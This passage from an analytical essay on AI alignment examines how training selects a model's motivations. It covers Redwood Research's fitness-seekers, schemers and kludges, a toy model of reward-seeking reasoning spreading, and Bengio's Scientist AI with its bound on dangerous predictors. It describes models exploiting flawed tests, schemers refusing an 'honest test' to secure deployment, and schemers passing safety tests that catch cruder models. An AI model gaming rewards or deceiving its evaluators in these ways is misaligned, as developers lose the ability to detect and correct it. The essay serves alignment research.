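Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from a pretrained model, so the relevant measure of a goal is how far the model has to change to acquire it. On a linear model, gradient descent finds the solution nearest to its starting point. Suppose pretraining left the coin-and-power agent with weights (0.2, 1). Its score for the training option is then 1.4 instead of 1, and gradient descent corrects this by moving the weights to (0.04, 0.92). Almost all the weight is still on power, although the weight vector (0.4, 0.2) fits equally well and is less than half as long.

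A pretrained language model can already imitate people with many different aims. Adopting one of those aims may take only a small change to its weights, even if the aim has no short description. Emergent misalignment is consistent with this, since the broad harmful rule took a smaller change in the weights than the narrow one. Neither the count over random programs nor the volume of random weights accounts for training that starts from a pretrained model.

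Reinforcement learning adds another restriction, because it can reinforce only what the model tries. If the starting model would take some action once in a billion attempts, and training consists of a million attempts, the chance that the action ever occurs is about 0.1%. The norm and margin theorems don't include this restriction, since they assume a fixed set of examples available from the start of training. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without picking up forms of cheating that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them.

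### Motivations selected by the behaviour they cause

The behavioral selection model is a way to work out which motivations would cause their own survival, without considering the network's weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses it to compare kinds of misaligned AI. In this model, a motivation is any computation in the network that promotes actions it predicts will bring about some outcome. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that earn reward, along with the computations that produced them. A motivation is fit if the actions it causes in training increase its influence on the network after deployment.

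Consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a second model. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which motivations influence the deployed agent, and the deployed agent in turn affects the long-term future. Three kinds of motivation are about equally fit:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, influence after deployment, or something else that closely determines which motivations survive.
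- A schemer wants something that comes later in the chain, such as long-term power, and needs influence after deployment to get it.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower aims, such as passing tests in one context and pleasing the scorer in another, that together earn the highest reward.

If some of the tests are wrong, all three write code that passes them anyway. A model whose goals match its developers' does not, so it receives less reward. Redwood Research notes that developers can narrow this gap in reward, for example by telling the model during training that exploiting a flawed test is acceptable.

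The three kinds can behave very differently once training ends. One proposed check is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the model control over its own reward inside a sealed environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept if it believes the offer is real. A schemer, or a fitness-seeker that wants influence after deployment, has reason to refuse, because accepting could stop the developers from deploying it.

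### What decides between equally fit motivations

Selection by behaviour can't distinguish between motivations that cause the same behaviour. Proponents of the model call everything else that affects which motivation training produces "implicit priors", and these include most of the considerations that Hubinger and Carlsmith raised.

| Implicit prior | What it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Motivations close to the pretrained model's | Reinforcement learning may be too weak to replace them |
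| Simplicity | Fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges | One goal for every context may take fewer weights |
| Number of possible goals | Schemers over fitness-seekers | Almost any long-term goal would do |
| Speed | Kludges over fitness-seekers, and fitness-seekers over schemers | Habits take less reasoning than working out what a distant goal requires |
| Disuse | Fitness-seekers over schemers | Training never exercises a schemer's reasons for giving up reward |
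| Prominence of the intended goal | The developers' intended motivation | Developers may describe it to the model at length |

The order in which motivations form may matter too, and could favour any of them.

The table gives the direction of each bias but not its size, so we can't use it to determine which motivation training selects. One commenter objected that counting arguments aren't valid unless they rest on a discussion of the network's actual prior. That is correct, but the objection also applies to the simplicity and speed rows. Moreover, the prior that matters is that of a pretrained model partway through reinforcement learning, which is even harder to study than the prior over random weights.

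The theorems bear most directly on the disuse row. Redwood Research suggests that a schemer needs extra circuitry for the rule "seek reward only while this serves my goal", and that this circuitry might gradually disappear if training never uses it. Plain gradient descent wouldn't cause this in a linear model, because it doesn't change any part of the weights that has no effect on the model's outputs in training. Weight decay would shrink that part. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. With η at 10⁻⁴ and λ at 0.1, an unused weight keeps 90% of its size after 10,000 steps and 37% after 100,000. The disuse argument therefore depends on weight decay, which is an explicit setting, and on the length of training. It also assumes that the unused circuitry shares no weights with anything the model does use, which is doubtful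 in a real network.

Developers also select among finished models, and no theorem about a single training run covers the effect of that selection. Suppose one training run in ten produces a schemer that always passes the company's safety tests, while the other nine produce reward-seekers that pass one time in ten. Then 53% of the models that pass are schemers, even though gradient descent produced reward-seekers nine times as often. Redwood Research warns of this kind of effect, in which training away misaligned models that are easy to notice leaves ones that are harder to notice.

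### How reasoning about reward could spread

A toy model from 2026 follows the competition between reward-seeking and narrower habits. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about how to get reward or doesn't. If p is the probability that it does, the expected reward is

p·r + (1 − p)·l,

where r is the average reward with such reasoning and l the average without it. If training follows the gradient of this expression, the log-odds of p rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(r − l). Reasoning about reward therefore spreads only while r is higher than l, and it spreads slowly at first if it is rare. Meanwhile l improves as the model learns habits that suit the task. Once l has caught up with r, nothing favours reasoning about reward any longer.

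The number of training environments can determine whether training favors reasoning about reward or the habits. If reasoning about reward carries over from one environment to another and the habits don't, training in any environment raises p, but each habit improves only in its own environment. Suppose r stays at 0.6, l starts at 0.3 in every environment, and learning is otherwise equally fast. If p starts at 1%, reasoning about reward takes over when there are more than about 125 environments. If p starts at 0.1%, the threshold is about 1,200.

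Whether training selects habits or reasoning about reward depends on how likely the model was to reason about reward at the start, how fast each skill improves, and how well each transfers. It doesn't depend on final fitness, because habits could eventually earn just as much reward. Researchers could measure the three factors in small language models, and reward-seeking reasoning has already appeared in real training runs, but nobody has tested the equations on such a run. The equations also don't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, because both reason about reward in training.

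Even a well-tested account of how training selects motivations would leave a lot out. A capable model might change its motivations by reflecting on them, or pick up new ones from other copies of itself after deployment. Proponents of the behavioral selection model think such processes could matter more than training.

### A predictor with only one best answer

If ties between equally good solutions cause the trouble, one remedy is a training objective with only one best solution. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system trained on such an objective. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories. A theory gets more weight the better it predicts the data, and its weight falls exponentially with the length of its description. The best solution is to return the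 Bayesian posterior probability for every question.

The proposal defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A predictor at the optimum cannot have such a preference, because it can give only one answer.

Unlike strict properness, the formal version by Bengio and colleagues also determines the answers to questions about harm that are absent from the data. At the optimum, two predictors with different internal mechanisms would give the same answer to every question the objective covers. A hidden goal could exist in the weights but could not change any of the predictor's answers. Drawing conclusions about goals from the learned function is much easier for a predictor than for an agent, because a predictor can affect the world only through its answers.

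Bengio and colleagues also turn the definition of goal-directedness into a symmetry condition. In their example, a counter moves left or right at random, and published forecasts can shift the odds. If a predictor treats left and right as mirror images, any push towards +5 from one position comes with an equal push towards −5 from the mirror-image position, so it can't steer the counter to +5 from every position. It could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They prove that the exact posterior satisfies the general condition, but a trained approximation may not.

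With finite data there is still no tie, but the answers depend on the prior. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well and only one of them predicts that an action will cause harm. An ordinary network may commit to either. If the theories' descriptions are equally long, the posterior probability of harm is 50%, which is a clear warning. If the theory that predicts harm takes ten more bits to describe, its weight is 1,024 times smaller and the probability drops to about 0.1%. The number of bits depends on the language used, so the objection to "simplicity" applies here too, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves the choice of language open. But designers would at least make that choice explicitly, so other people could inspect it.

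Imperfect optimization does bring the tie back, because many different predictors share any given loss above the minimum. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, even behind a guardrail that withholds answers the predictor itself considers risky. They prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

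R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, at any level of loss, among networks with random starting weights. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is therefore at most R × C, which would be one in a million if R were 10⁻¹² and C were a million.

The factor R describes what Guess and Check would find at a given loss, and the factor C limits how much worse training can be than Guess and Check. The proof is short, and its significance depends on the size of these two factors. The reason for expecting C to be small is that the objective never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, which removes the direct pressure towards goals that reinforcement learning creates. This doesn't show that training stays close to random sampling. In small image networks, SGD and Guess and Check reached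 quite different accuracies after both had fitted the training data.

The argument for a small R is a counting argument that favours safety. A predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes to do serious harm. Suppose a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users, and 1% of predictors make any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the share of dangerous predictors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and don't assume independence. They also consider a more general idealized case, in which the errors of predictors with equal loss are spread evenly over all directions in a high-dimensional space. With a million dimensions, the chance that 100 chosen ones contain even 1% of the squared error is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰.

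These numbers fail for the same reason as the count that predicted overfitting. Neither accounts for the fact that one mechanism can produce all of a network's answers, and so could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If a millionth of the predictors at some loss contained such a mechanism, R would be at least 10⁻⁶. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their bound weakens if harmful errors lie along flat directions, which fill a lot of volume, and that they haven't established a small R for any specific harm.

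Rare questions are another weak point, because the objective is an average. Suppose questions about safety get 1% of the weight and the total loss is 0.001. The loss on those questions could still be as high as 0.1. If the loss is KL divergence from the posterior, the predictor could estimate the risk of harm at 10% on every such question when the posterior probability is 25%.

The starting weights also matter. Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, though they think experiments that do so could provide useful evidence. The short-term plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail. Such a guardrail could keep tendencies from the original model until training gets very close to the optimum. Searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow range of loss would test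 the claim that R is small. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.
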